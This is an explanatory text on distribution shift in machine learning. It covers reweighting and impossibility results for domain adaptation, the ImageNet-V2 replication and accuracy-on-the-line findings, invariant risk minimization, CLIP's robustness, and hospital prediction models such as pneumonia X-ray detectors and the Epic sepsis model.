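(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 10,000 reviews, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to about 27,800, so the effective sample size is 3,600. The weighted estimate is roughly as noisy as an unweighted one from 3,600 reviews.

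Shimodaira showed that weighting isn't always worth the loss in effective sample size. If the model is flexible enough to describe the true relation between inputs and labels, ordinary training already finds that relation in large samples, and weighting only adds noise. Weighting helps when every available model is somewhat wrong, because the best approximation then depends on which inputs matter most. For moderate samples he proposed partial weighting, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become about 0.75 and 2.24. The effective sample size rises to 8,000, but the weighted data now represent a mix of 75% books and 25% kitchen appliances instead of equal shares.

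The effective sample size falls quickly as the overlap shrinks. If only ten of the 10,000 training reviews were about kitchen appliances, each would need a weight of 500, and the effective sample size would be about 40. If none were, the formula would divide by zero. As with the Danish messages in the spam example, no set of weights on book reviews could then limit the error on kitchen reviews.

Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) divide the earlier theory by whether the two distributions cover the same inputs. If they do, reweighting can eventually reach the best performance possible under Q. Otherwise, the theory relies on bounds like the one above, which hold for a particular class of rules and don't generally lead to the best model for Q.

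For real text, the engineer also has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell the categories apart and using its odds that a review came from Q as the weight. This works poorly when the categories are very different, which is when reweighting is most needed. If the classifier assigns nearly every book review a 99% probability of being a book review, almost all the weights are close to zero, and the few unusual reviews that look like kitchen reviews dominate the result.

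### Assumptions that are not enough

An engineer without labels from Q can hope for three things: that the two categories' inputs are similar as measured using the class (D is small), that one rule works well for both categories (λ is small), and that the same input gets the same label in both (covariate shift). Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that if covariate shift and only one of the other two conditions hold, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, however many labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q it has.

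The two-worlds argument about the circus covers the case where λ is small but D is not. In each world, one rule labelled every animal correctly, but the sample wasn't enough to determine which rule it was.

Dropping the condition on λ leads to a stranger failure. Suppose a classifier uses only a review's length, and every rule in its class has the form "positive if longer than c words". Training reviews have even lengths from 2 to 1,000 words and deployment reviews have odd lengths from 1 to 999, with each length equally likely within its set. Training reviews longer than 100 words are positive. Any two rules in the class disagree on a range of lengths, and any range contains almost the same number of even and odd values. ½D is therefore at most 0.002, so the two sets of reviews are practically identical as measured by this class.

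In one possible world, odd-length reviews follow the same rule as even-length ones, and in another they follow the opposite rule, with short odd-length reviews being positive. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because a review of any given length always gets the same label. The labelled and unlabelled data are also the same in both, so any classifier is wrong at least half the time in one of them, as in the circus example. The only difference is λ, which is zero in the first world and about 1 in the second.

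This example is artificial, but it shows that covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it may seem. It requires identical inputs to have the same labels in training and deployment, but it doesn't require this of similar inputs. If no deployment review is identical to a training review, the assumption alone gives the engineer no information. Ben-David and colleagues also showed that reweighting isn't a safe default, because it can do better than ordinary training on one problem and worse on another with the same unlabelled data.

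Learning may take too much data even when all the relevant assumptions hold. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about P and Q. Suppose there are a million possible reviews, all equally likely under P, half of them positive and half negative with no pattern. Q contains either all the positive reviews or all the negative ones. No review is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, and a rule that gives every review the same label is perfect under Q, so the engineer only has to find out which half Q contains.

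To do so, the engineer needs at least one review that appears in both the labelled and unlabelled samples. With 100 reviews in each, the chance of a match is about 1%. With 30 labelled reviews and 100,000 unlabelled ones, it is about 94%. This agrees with the positive half of Ben-David and Urner's result, that in some settings most of the large sample can be unlabelled examples from Q, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

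Another response is to train for a range of possible shifts instead of identifying the actual one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, found that the guarantee for ordinary training gets worse in proportion to the distance between P and Q, and gave an example in which this can't be improved. They then analysed distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst risk over all distributions within a chosen distance r of the training data. A larger r is more likely to include Q but makes the model more conservative than necessary if the shift is small. Choosing r well therefore requires some information about the size of the shift. If the engineer knows only its direction, a related method that limits how fast the loss can grow with distance may have a better guarantee.

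### When matching the two categories raises the error

The bound on the risk under Q suggests trying to reduce D. If D is large because reviews of books and blenders use different words, the engineer can train a neural network to turn each review into a list of numbers (a representation) that keeps information about the sentiment but not the category. Many adaptation methods since the mid-2010s train the network to classify the labelled reviews correctly while making it as hard as possible for a second classifier to tell the categories apart.

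Han Zhao and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* that this can raise the error under Q, even when both goals are fully met. The bound also applies to the new representation, but λ now refers to rules that use only that representation, and reducing D can increase it. For example, the network might map enthusiastic book reviews and angry kitchen reviews to the same numbers, and disappointed book reviews and happy kitchen reviews to a second set. The two categories would match perfectly, but a classifier that labeled every book review correctly would mislabel every kitchen review. A single rule on the original words might have classified both correctly, but the representation has discarded the information that rule needs.

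Matching unavoidably causes errors when the share of positive reviews differs between categories. Suppose half of all book reviews are positive, but 90% of kitchen reviews are. After a perfect match, any classifier predicts "positive" equally often in both categories. If it does so for a share p of reviews, its error is at least |p − 0.5| on books and at least |p − 0.9| on kitchen appliances. These two minimums add up to at least 0.4, so a classifier with an error of 5% on books has an error of at least 35% on kitchen appliances. Making it more accurate on books raises that minimum. The 2019 theorem has the same form but uses a different measure of distance and also covers imperfect matches.

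The Amazon benchmark can't reveal this problem, because all four categories contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. In experiments on images of digits, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy under Q rose quickly at the start of training and then declined.

### Repairing a certified classifier

These methods aim to keep a classifier accurate on every input, but a system can also decline to answer when it isn't confident. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies selective predictors, classifiers that answer only when a confidence score is above a threshold. Two numbers describe their performance: precision, the share of answers that are correct, and coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer.

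Before deployment, an engineer can certify the precision on a fresh labelled sample. To certify 90% precision, the engineer counts the errors among the answers and calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 10%. The threshold passes if this probability is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, 29 answers without an error are enough, because 0.9^29 is about 4.7%. The guarantee applies only to data from the same distribution as the sample.

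One of the study's datasets was CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. The system has to assign each request to one of 150 purposes, but out-of-scope requests fit none of them. The benchmark already contains a shift, because these requests make up 18.18% of the official test set and 6.25% of the data that Priye and colleagues used for evaluation. They also created shifts of known size and tested repairs on five trained models, with 30 repetitions for each.

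They first raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30% without changing what either kind of request looked like. Precision under the old threshold fell to 75.3%, below the certified 90%. Because they knew the old and new shares, they could resample the calibration data to match the new mix exactly and choose a new threshold. This raised precision to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests.

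Part of this loss comes from having less calibration data. If 6.25% of the calibration requests are out of scope, resampling to a 30% share means keeping all of those and discarding most of the rest, which leaves about a fifth of the sample. The new mix also contains more requests that the system should decline. When a classifier had to estimate the change from unlabelled requests, coverage was higher, at 68.7%, but precision reached only 86.7%. That is below the target, so the certificate would no longer have held for an engineer who relied on the estimated weights.

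Priye and colleagues simulated concept shift by turning a fraction of the system's confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting can't correct for this shift because P(X) doesn't change, so every weight is 1. With a 5% shift, recalibrating on newly labelled requests brought precision back to 91.3%, but coverage fell to 51.7%. With a 10% shift, no threshold passed in any repetition, so the system stopped answering.

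The system fails so abruptly partly because the number of labels needed for certification depends on the margin between the true error rate and the permitted one. One of the study's calculations covers fifty groups of inputs certified at the same time, with a permitted error rate of 10%. For an 80% chance of passing, each group needs 450 labeled examples if the true error rate is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%. A concept shift that uses up most of the margin can therefore make certification impractical even though the system still meets its target.

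Fresh labels also help only if someone notices they are needed. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for a change at 40 points. For a concept shift of 2.5%, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time, and by then the system had already answered many requests under the old threshold.

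## ImageNet classifiers on a rebuilt test set

The difference between book reviews and blender reviews is obvious, but a shift is harder to notice when a new test set comes from the same source and the same procedure as the one it replaces. For almost ten years, image recognition researchers had measured their progress on the fixed test sets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure, then ran existing classifiers on the new images.

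### Rebuilding the test sets

The makers of ImageNet searched the photo site Flickr for each class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the correct pictures. Recht and colleagues repeated these steps with Flickr photos from about the same years. They showed workers grids of 48 candidates with a definition of the class, and at least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it.

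The grids also contained some of the original test images, so Recht and colleagues could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each class of the old test set. They then drew ten new images per class to match that distribution, which gave the 10,000 images now known as ImageNet-V2. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two graduate students on the team labelled them.

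| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Points lost | Old rank → new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet: VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
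| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |

Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. A year earlier, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht et al., 2018) had reported losses of 4 to 10 points for a range of deep networks. ImageNet researchers also count how often the right label is among a model's five best guesses. By that measure, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, about the same score as the best model of 2013 on the old images.

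The ranking hardly changed, however. A straight line predicts the new ImageNet accuracy well from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2%

For CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69.

### Overfitting or shift

Researchers had tuned their models on the old test images for years, so the old scores may have been too high. This adds a third bracket to the earlier decomposition. If P is the source of the old test images and Q the source of the new ones,

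new error − old error = (risk under P − old error) + (risk under Q − risk under P) + (new error − risk under Q)

The first bracket measures overfitting to the old test set, the second the effect of the shift, and the third the sampling error in the new set. Sampling error explains little of the difference in accuracy, because with 10,000 images a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and even a 99.99% interval extends only two.

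On ImageNet, each point that models gained on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. Recht and colleagues took these slopes as evidence against overfitting. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, those models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, and gains on the old images should have brought smaller and smaller gains there.

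The finite-class bound from the spam example makes this less surprising. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, which researchers used as a test set. If they had compared a million classifiers, all fixed in advance, there would be at most a 5% chance that the best score was more than 1.3 points too high. In practice, researchers design new models after seeing earlier scores, which can lead to faster overfitting. But Recht and colleagues suggested that standard training methods produce models that behave much alike, so the number of truly different candidates may be small.

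The slope can't rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues conceded that tuning might have raised all the scores by about the same amount, which would not change the slope. To test for that, they would have needed new images from exactly the original distribution, such as a part of the original collection that its makers had withheld.

Recht et al. showed directly that small changes in how images are selected can produce a drop in accuracy this large. From the same pool of Flickr candidates, they built two more test sets that differ from ImageNet-V2 only in how often workers had to select an image as matching its label.

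| Images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photos, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them, about the whole range of scores among the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet. The first row is odd because the classifiers scored almost 12 points lower on the matched images than on the old test set, even though the matched images looked slightly easier. The old test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements.

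### Noise in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the accuracy drop to noise in the selection frequencies, which were measured with only about ten workers per image. The Flickr pool contains many poor images, while ImageNet's images had already passed one round of selection. A Flickr candidate that scores 0.75 is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a mediocre image that scored well by chance. As a result, matching the measured frequencies fills the new test set with harder images than the old one.

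They illustrate this with a simple model in which the true frequencies average 0.6 in ImageNet and 0.5 in the Flickr pool, with bell-like spreads (beta distributions with parameters 3, 2 and 2, 2). If n workers judge each image, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + 4) resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. With ten workers, 29% of the mixture resembles the unfiltered pool, and the average true frequency is 0.57 instead of 0.6. Forty workers would reduce the unfiltered share to 9%.

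Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image in the new set and in part of the old one. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set scored four and a half points lower, where it had earlier appeared to score two points higher. Both averages were higher than in the 2019 measurements, perhaps because the team hired only workers with a good record on the site and changed a few other details of the set-up. But the bias also shows up in the original data. When the team repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the loss in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

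To estimate how the classifiers would do if the true frequencies matched, they reweighted the new images by the 40-worker frequencies, which cut the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are still slightly noisy. Using a statistical model that allows for the remaining noise, they estimated the loss at 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

Some of the 3.6 points may also come from how the test sets were built. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what they are shown, and the model doesn't account for this. The old images passed both an earlier and a later group of judges, whose standards probably differed, while the new images passed only the later group. The rest could come from a further shift or from the uniform overfitting that Recht and colleagues couldn't exclude.

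The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that better models lose less accuracy. There is still no sign of the diminishing returns that heavy overfitting would have caused. The main conclusion still holds, since a test set with harder images is a shifted test set. But the shift is less mysterious, because most of the loss now comes from a property of the images that people can measure.

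### Accuracy on the line

The straight line remained after the correction, and other researchers found similar lines for much larger shifts. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy under Q (vertical axis) against its accuracy on new cases from P (horizontal axis). If a shift didn't affect accuracy, all the points would lie on the diagonal. For many shifts, they lie below it but close to a single line.

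The points fall closest to a straight line on a probit scale, which stretches the axes near 0% and 100%. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2 for about 98%. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy under Q that the line accounts for on this scale.

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
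|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The old test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

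The satellite and wildlife images come from WILDS, a 2021 benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues. It collects distribution shifts that arise in real applications rather than artificial ones such as added fog.

On CIFAR-10, very different methods, from nearest neighbours to deep networks, fell on the same line. Models trained on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the data also fell on it, and more data from P only moved a model further up the line.

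The earlier bounds on the risk under Q don't predict this. They only limit how far a model can lie from the diagonal, and would allow two models with the same accuracy under P to differ widely under Q. Miller and colleagues offered a simple model in which a line does appear. Inputs from two equally common classes form round clouds of spread σ, centred at μ and −μ. The shift multiplies μ by α, moves it by a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. For a linear classifier with weights θ of length 1, the probit of its accuracy under P is θ·μ/σ. Under Q the same calculation gives

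probit of new accuracy = (α/γ) · probit of old accuracy + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, and θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. When d is 100,000, that is about 0.003, so the last term nearly vanishes and all classifiers fall on a line of slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, an accuracy of 97.7% becomes 91.9%, and 84.1% becomes 75.8%.

This derivation requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary chooses Δ after seeing θ, the last term can be large and different for every model. The shape of the noise also matters. When Miller and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44 for noise of equal strength in every direction and 0.93 for noise that varied in the same directions as the images.

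### Where the line weakens or reverses

In Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, the task is to detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy under P scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital, so accuracy under P was almost no help in predicting which models would work there.

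Higher accuracy under P can also come with lower accuracy under Q. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and an animal's outline identifies it correctly in 75% of photos under both P and Q. The background (grass or sand) gives the right answer in 90% of photos under P but only 10% under Q. A classifier that follows the background in a share s of photos and the outline in the rest has an accuracy of (75 + 15s)% under P and (75 − 65s)% under Q. As s increases, accuracy under Q falls by more than four times as much as accuracy under P rises.

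Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in practice. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy under P had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences under P were small, but they became obvious when the team used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features.

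They also showed how an earlier large study could have missed this. When they kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines merged into a vertical band, which makes accuracy under P look merely uninformative. Four of five further datasets showed some reversal, including Waterbirds, in which the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. In such cases, the common practice of picking the model with the best accuracy under P would miss the best models for Q.

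Noise is another cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved for a linear model that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy under Q poor. They also observed the two accuracies moving in opposite directions. Plausibly, a model fits the noisy examples by putting weight on irrelevant features, which does little damage until a shift changes those features.

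Even on CIFAR-10, an engineer can easily build a model that breaks the pattern. Replacing the answers of the best classifier in the first table with random guesses on 14.5% of images lowers its accuracy to 85.6% on the old test set and about 83% on the new one. The real classifier with an old accuracy of 85.6% scored only 73.1% on the new set. The line describes the models people tend to train, not all possible models, so Miller and colleagues stated the relation as a conjecture for named pairs of datasets and models trained in the ordinary way.

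Estimating the slope of the line also requires labelled examples from Q, and a line fitted for one hospital or one year may not hold for the next. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to avoid some of the labelling. Where accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other tend to lie on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes only unlabelled images. This makes the accuracy line more useful, but the match between the two lines is also an observed pattern with no guarantee that it will hold.

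### Looking for features that hold in every environment

If models fail because they rely on grass, one remedy is to train them not to. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, used cows in pastures and camels in deserts as their opening example. Their method requires training data from several environments, such as different countries, with a record of which example came from which. It looks for a representation h of the input, and a classifier w on top of it, that solve

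minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘h), where w must also be the best possible classifier on h in every environment e

Rₑ is the risk in environment e. The condition rules out features whose relation to the label changes between environments.

In the cow example, cows and grass are coded as +1, and camels and sand as −1. The classifier predicts the label by multiplying a feature by w. Under squared loss, the best w is the average product of feature and label. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of photos from one country and 80% from another. The best w is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first country and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the second, so no single w is best in both. The outline matches in 75% of photos in both countries, so w = 0.5 is best in each. Ordinary training on the pooled photos would favour the background, which matches the animal in 85% of them.

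Searching over all representations with this condition is too hard, so in practice the method minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ · gₑ²]

where gₑ is the rate at which the risk in environment e changes as all the model's outputs are scaled up. If gₑ isn't zero, rescaling the model would improve it in that environment, so it isn't the best there. A larger λ puts more weight on the condition.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on handwritten digits with an artificial colour cue. The colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training scored about 17% on the test set, and invariant risk minimization scored about 67%. A classifier using shape alone could score at most 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

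The method dropped the background only because grass matched cows at different rates in the two countries. If the rate had been 90% in both, the background would have passed the test too. As in the circus example, training data can't show that a relation that held in every observed environment will hold in the next.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, then compared it with other methods more strictly (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2021). They built DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets that each contain several environments, and tuned every method with the same effort. They also fixed the rules for choosing a model's settings, since a researcher who chooses them by looking at test results is using information an engineer wouldn't have. No method beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average. Miller and colleagues cite similar findings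 for ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images in WILDS, where several other robustness techniques also failed to beat ordinary training.

Later work suggests that the two kinds of experiment differ in how simple the misleading cue is. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), coloured digits roughly meet the conditions that such methods need, because colour is a simple signal that shifts strongly between environments. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once. Even on a version of the coloured digits, invariant risk minimization had only a modest advantage over ordinary training. With 500 training images, it reached 72% accuracy and ordinary training reached 69%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91% and 90%, while a model given only grey digits reached 93%.

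Other recent results favour special methods when the false cue is strong. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) covers the case of several labelled sources and very few unlabelled images from Q. Its method, which trains for a range of plausible target distributions, beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and by 6.6 on coloured digits. Some older adaptation methods did worse than ordinary training, because matching the inputs of two sources can align the image backgrounds rather than the birds.

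These gains require knowledge that is often missing. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a method for finding the classifier that performs best in the worst case, but the engineer must first supply a diagram of which relations may change. Zhai concluded in his thesis, *Contextures* (2025), that simpler heuristics, such as reweighting the training examples, usually don't work as expected under a shift.

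### Training on broader data

The clearest gains over the line came from changing the training data. In 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Without any ImageNet training, CLIP can classify a photo by comparing it with a written description of each class. Its best version scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test set, the same as a standard network called ResNet-101. On ImageNet-V2, CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 64.3%. The line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts 64.4% for both, so CLIP was nearly six points above it. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 25.2%.

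CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways, any of which might explain its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes separately: the amount of training data, its distribution, the use of text in training, the use of text in classification, and the loss function. For one comparison, they recovered the original Flickr captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photos so that they could train a CLIP-style model on ImageNet's own images. In their experiments, the more diverse training distribution accounted for most of the robustness, and the other four factors accounted for little or none.

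This fits what Miller and colleagues had found with smaller models, where extra data from P never lifted a model above the line. Pretraining on data from a different source sometimes did. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied directly to CIFAR-10 images lost less accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set than networks trained on CIFAR-10. Pretraining on ImageNet also changed the line for wildlife camera images, but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's variety of camera angles helps with animals but not with pictures taken from straight above. If so, an engineer needs pretraining data that vary in the same ways as Q will.

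Further training on the narrower task, called fine-tuning, can undo part of the gain. Miller and colleagues describe concurrent experiments in which fine-tuning made pretrained models more accurate but moved them closer to the ordinary line.

A simpler explanation for CLIP's success is that its training data already contained images like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) examined this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They extracted two datasets from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, one with only natural photos and the other with only drawings, paintings and other renditions. CLIP models trained on one style and tested on the other lost much of the robustness that models trained on the full mixture appear to have. They concluded that much of CLIP's performance on supposedly unfamiliar styles comes from having seen those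 styles in training.

On this account, broad data help mostly by bringing P closer to Q, which benefits anyone whose deployment cases resemble something on the web. Engineers who use broad data must also choose how much of each source to include, as developers of language models do.

Training on a large part of the web didn't by itself make large vision-language models ignore incidental features of an image, such as the background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a benchmark of questions about images in which such a feature points to the wrong answer. The best model it covers answered 37.9% correctly, though newer models may do better.

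Broad pretraining data also makes a shift harder to measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that invariant learning needs environment labels, and that the developers of many large models disclose little or nothing about their pretraining data. Recht and colleagues could retrace how ImageNet's makers chose images because the procedure was public. Without similar information about a model's pretraining data, an outside engineer often can't tell whether new test images lie outside its training distribution.

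## Hospital prediction models in new hospitals and later years

Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and record-keeping, so a medical model may face a distribution shift as soon as a second hospital installs it. Researchers have studied this in models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and models that warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Both kinds did worse in new hospitals than in their original tests, but distribution shift was only one of the reasons.

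### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used X-rays from the Indiana University network only to test pneumonia detection.

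The measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of the disease than to a randomly chosen non-case. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
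| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Moving a detector between NIH and Mount Sinai lowered its AUC by 0.055 in one direction and 0.085 in the other. The single-hospital detectors showed no significant loss in Indiana, but only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays were positive for pneumonia, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

In the bottom row, the detector trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled score is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so a model can do well on pooled data just by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

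A rule could ignore the lungs and rank every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. At these rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the non-cases come from NIH. If we draw one case and one non-case at random, the rule ranks them correctly when the case is from Mount Sinai and the non-case is from NIH, which happens 73% of the time. In another 25% of draws, both come from the same hospital, and each tie counts as half. The total is about 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

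To test whether a network could use this rule, the researchers trained one to identify the hospital from the image alone. It was right for 99.95% of X-rays from NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens wouldn't have prevented this, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

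They then varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate in the training set at 5%. Each training set drew on 10,000 patients from each hospital. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise shows that the network used the shortcut, and the fall suggests that it also learned less about pneumonia itself, although the confidence intervals of the two Indiana figures overlap.

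Even a model trained only on one hospital's patients can learn a shortcut, such as relying on which scanner took the X-ray. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognising the department helps to predict the disease.

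Some of the difference in pneumonia rates came from the labels. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. The patients also differed. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

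Testing in other hospitals doesn't expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model might learn to detect the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could do well in any hospital that uses chest tubes and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Epic Systems sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Hundreds of hospitals installed its original sepsis model, which uses a patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

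Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine, which was not one of the three health systems whose data Epic used to develop it. They analysed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

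With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the flagged patients (12%) had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The model caught 33% of the cases, whereas flagging 18% of hospitalisations at random would have caught 18%. Clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of the cases the model caught.

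### Three possible causes of the gap

Michigan's patients may simply be harder to assess. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This is distribution shift in the strict sense, because the mix of patients differs between hospitals while the prediction task stays the same.

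The 2021 study also used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to the one used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Teams that define sepsis differently can get different AUCs from the same model and the same patients. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

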